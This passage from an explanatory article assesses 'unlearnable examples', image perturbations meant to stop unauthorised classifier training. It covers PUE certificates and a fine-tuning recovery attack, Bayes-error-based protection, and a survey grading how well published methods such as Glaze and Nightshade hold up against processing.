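The certificate covers random draws of the weights, but a trainer searches for weights that work. Wang and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on PUE-protected pictures and found that corresponding weights differed with a standard deviation of 0.01. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so two of these networks are typically about 0.01 × √11,000,000 = 33 apart, far more than the largest certified radius of 1. Wang and colleagues argue that the random noise still covers such networks because it spreads each weight over a much wider range. That holds for each weight separately, but it doesn't bound the accuracy of the particular network a trainer ends up with.

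The PUE paper includes a recovery attack on a network trained normally on PUE-protected CIFAR-10. The attack fine-tunes the network on a clean fifth of the training set while limiting how far its weights can move. It raised accuracy from 11.62% to 72.37%, compared with 78.55% for a network trained on error-minimising noise, and most of the recovery was possible within a weight radius of 1. The attack reached only 12.98% when it started from the certified surrogate. A certificate can therefore hold for one network even though small weight changes would make another network, trained on the same images, much more accurate.

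The attack is less worrying as a countermeasure than it looks, because a trainer with a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 can reach 84% to 88% accuracy by training on that fifth alone. The trainer therefore gains nothing by starting from the network trained on the protected data.

The certificate also doesn't cover other architectures, pretrained starting weights, or pictures that the trainer has cleaned or mixed with others. If the protector can't access the data the model will eventually work on and samples 5,000 similar pictures instead, the certified accuracy rises by about 5 points. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues list wider coverage first among the improvements they want. Computing a certificate on an older graphics processor took about one hour for CIFAR-10 and 26.4 hours for the ImageNet classes. The certificate takes little computation and is a useful extra check on how stable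 the protection is near one network, but it can't replace the tests with other networks and countermeasures.

### Raising the lowest possible error

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the data instead of a trained network. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach. If pictures that look exactly alike are cats 70% of the time and dogs 30%, the best possible classifier labels them all "cat" and is wrong 30% of the time.

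Two photographs are almost never identical, so they estimate the Bayes error from similar ones. For each picture xᵢ, the estimated probability of class c is

p(c) = the sum of s(xⱼ, xᵢ) over other pictures of class c / the sum of s(xⱼ, xᵢ) over all other pictures,

where s is close to 1 when a ResNet-18 gives the two pictures similar features and close to 0 when it doesn't. If the similarities to a picture add up to 6 for cats, 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else, "cat" has a probability of 0.6 and the picture's error is 0.4. The average of these errors over all pictures is the estimate. The protector then shifts the brightness values, within 8 levels, in the direction that raises it.

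Zhang and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, protection never lowers the estimated Bayes error of the dataset, even when some of the pictures have to stay clean. This guarantee is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. It sets no minimum for the increase, and it concerns the protected pictures. The trainer's model has to work on clean pictures, whose Bayes error stays the same. People can also still tell the protected cats from the protected dogs, so a classifier with a low error must exist. The increase is in the overlap between classes as one ResNet-18 represents them.

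On CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 5.65% to 24.53%, which would still allow about 75% accuracy on the protected pictures. A ResNet-18 trained on them reached only 28.12% accuracy on clean pictures, so the Bayes error alone can't explain the protection. Four other architectures reached between 18.14% and 30.54%.

The most striking result is the drop in accuracy to 69.68% when half the training data was protected. Training on fully clean data gave 95.12%, and training on the clean half alone gave 91.16%. The mixture therefore lost 25.44 points, while leaving out the protected half lost only 3.96, so the share of value removed is 642%. No earlier result at this budget came close to 200%. Parameter matching needed changes of up to 25 levels to do comparable harm.

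There are two reasons to repeat this experiment before relying on it. First, error-minimising noise left accuracy at 92.51% in the same half-and-half test, a difference of 23 points, but Zhang and colleagues put the average difference over all mixtures at about 8 points, so the advantage must be much smaller at some other proportions. Second, their main experiments with countermeasures cover adversarial training, but not compression, greyscale conversion or purification.

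### How researchers have tested existing methods

Zhang and colleagues graded published methods on three scales in their August 2026 survey. The first, transfer, is how much access to the trainer's model the protector needs. The second is the processing that the protection has survived. The third is evidence of use, which can come from the laboratory, from systems and people outside the researchers' control, or from sustained operation.

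Their table of methods against unauthorised training has 48 entries, including tools against image generators:

| What the survey grades | Number of methods |
|---|---|
| Transfer: works without access to the trainer's model | 46 |
| Transfer: needs such access | 2 |
| Processing: none survived | 25 |
| Processing: transformations such as compression | 9 |
| Processing: changes in training, such as adversarial training | 11 |
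| Processing: purification | 3 |
| Use: no evidence | 17 |
| Use: a proposed application or workflow | 28 |
| Use: outside evaluation | 3 |
| Use: sustained operation | 0 |

The first two rows are encouraging, since a protector rarely knows the trainer's model. PUE is one of the two exceptions. But just over half of the methods have not been shown to resist processing, and only three have evidence from outside the laboratory: Unlearnable Clusters, Glaze and MetaCloak, which protects pictures of a person against generators that learn to depict that person.

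A method with a good grade for processing can still fail some tests of that kind. The survey lists autoregressive noise and class-targeted adversarial examples as resistant to transformations, yet in APBench, JPEG compression raised model accuracy to about 84% for both. A protector should use the grade to see what researchers have tried, then look up the accuracy for the specific treatment.

The count of three may be slightly low, because the table rates Nightshade only as a proposed application. The survey counts studies with human users as outside evidence, and 185 people judged pictures from models poisoned with Nightshade. Wide availability, which Glaze has, isn't the same kind of evidence because it doesn't show how often a tool stops someone from imitating a style.

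Some companies train a classifier from pictures and labels that a customer uploads, without disclosing the architecture, starting weights or processing. A protector can have one of these companies train a model on the protected files, then test it on the clean pictures set aside at the start. This comes closer to a stranger's training than anything the protector can set up alone.
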